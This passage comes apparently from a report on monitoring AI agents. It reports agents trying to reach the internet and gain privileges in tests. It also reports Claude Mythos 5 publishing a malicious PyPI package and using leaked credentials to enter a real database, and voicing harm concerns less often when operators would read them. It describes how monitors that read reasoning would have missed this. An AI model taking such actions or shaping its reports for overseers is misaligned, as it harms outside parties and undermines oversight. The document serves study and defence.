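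Agents have tried to do things that testers want to prevent. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes tests in which agents must recreate a program by exploring how it behaves. Its researchers counted commands in which agents tried to reach the internet, open protected files, take apart the original program or gain extra privileges. Agents repeatedly tried the first two, and the model GLM-5.3 had the highest average count in every category. The researchers caution that these counts include blocked and failed attempts, and don't establish malicious intent or a successful escape.

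### What four incidents show about intent

More detailed evidence comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads. One of the machines leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter a company's database. The model's recklessness had produced the kind of malicious package that another agent might install.

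Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the four cases. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It revised this explanation in September and now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even though this could do harm.

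Anthropic supported the revision with experiments. When shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, Mythos 5 classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly stated this for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote about this possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

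Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This fits reckless code better than code meant to mislead a monitor. In one experiment, however, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when a question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, but calls the effect small.

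A monitor can also be misled without anyone intending it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A record of system calls doesn't depend on the model's explanation. But a monitor brings back some of that dependence if it gives the explanation to a second language model, as AgentBouncer does with the agent's stated reason for a tool call.

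Four cases are weak evidence of how often agents deceive. Even if half of all such incidents involved concealment, a random four would include no concealment one time in sixteen. These four weren't chosen at random. They involved one company's models in tests built by one partner, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off and the models instructed to attack something. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it hasn't yet studied the fourth incident in as much depth as the other three. It has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

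The assessment also leaves out a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, but the testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than the four runs, and found no other case as severe. However, the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model that misled a monitor while working offline could have left no such signs, so the scan provides little evidence of how often that happens.

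The developer can choose where to record the agent's test suite without first deciding whether the agent means harm. eBPF programs at LSM hooks have low overhead and resist argument races, so they are worth using where the system supports them, even if every agent is honest. A log that must also withstand deliberate tampering needs more protection, starting with sending its records to another machine.
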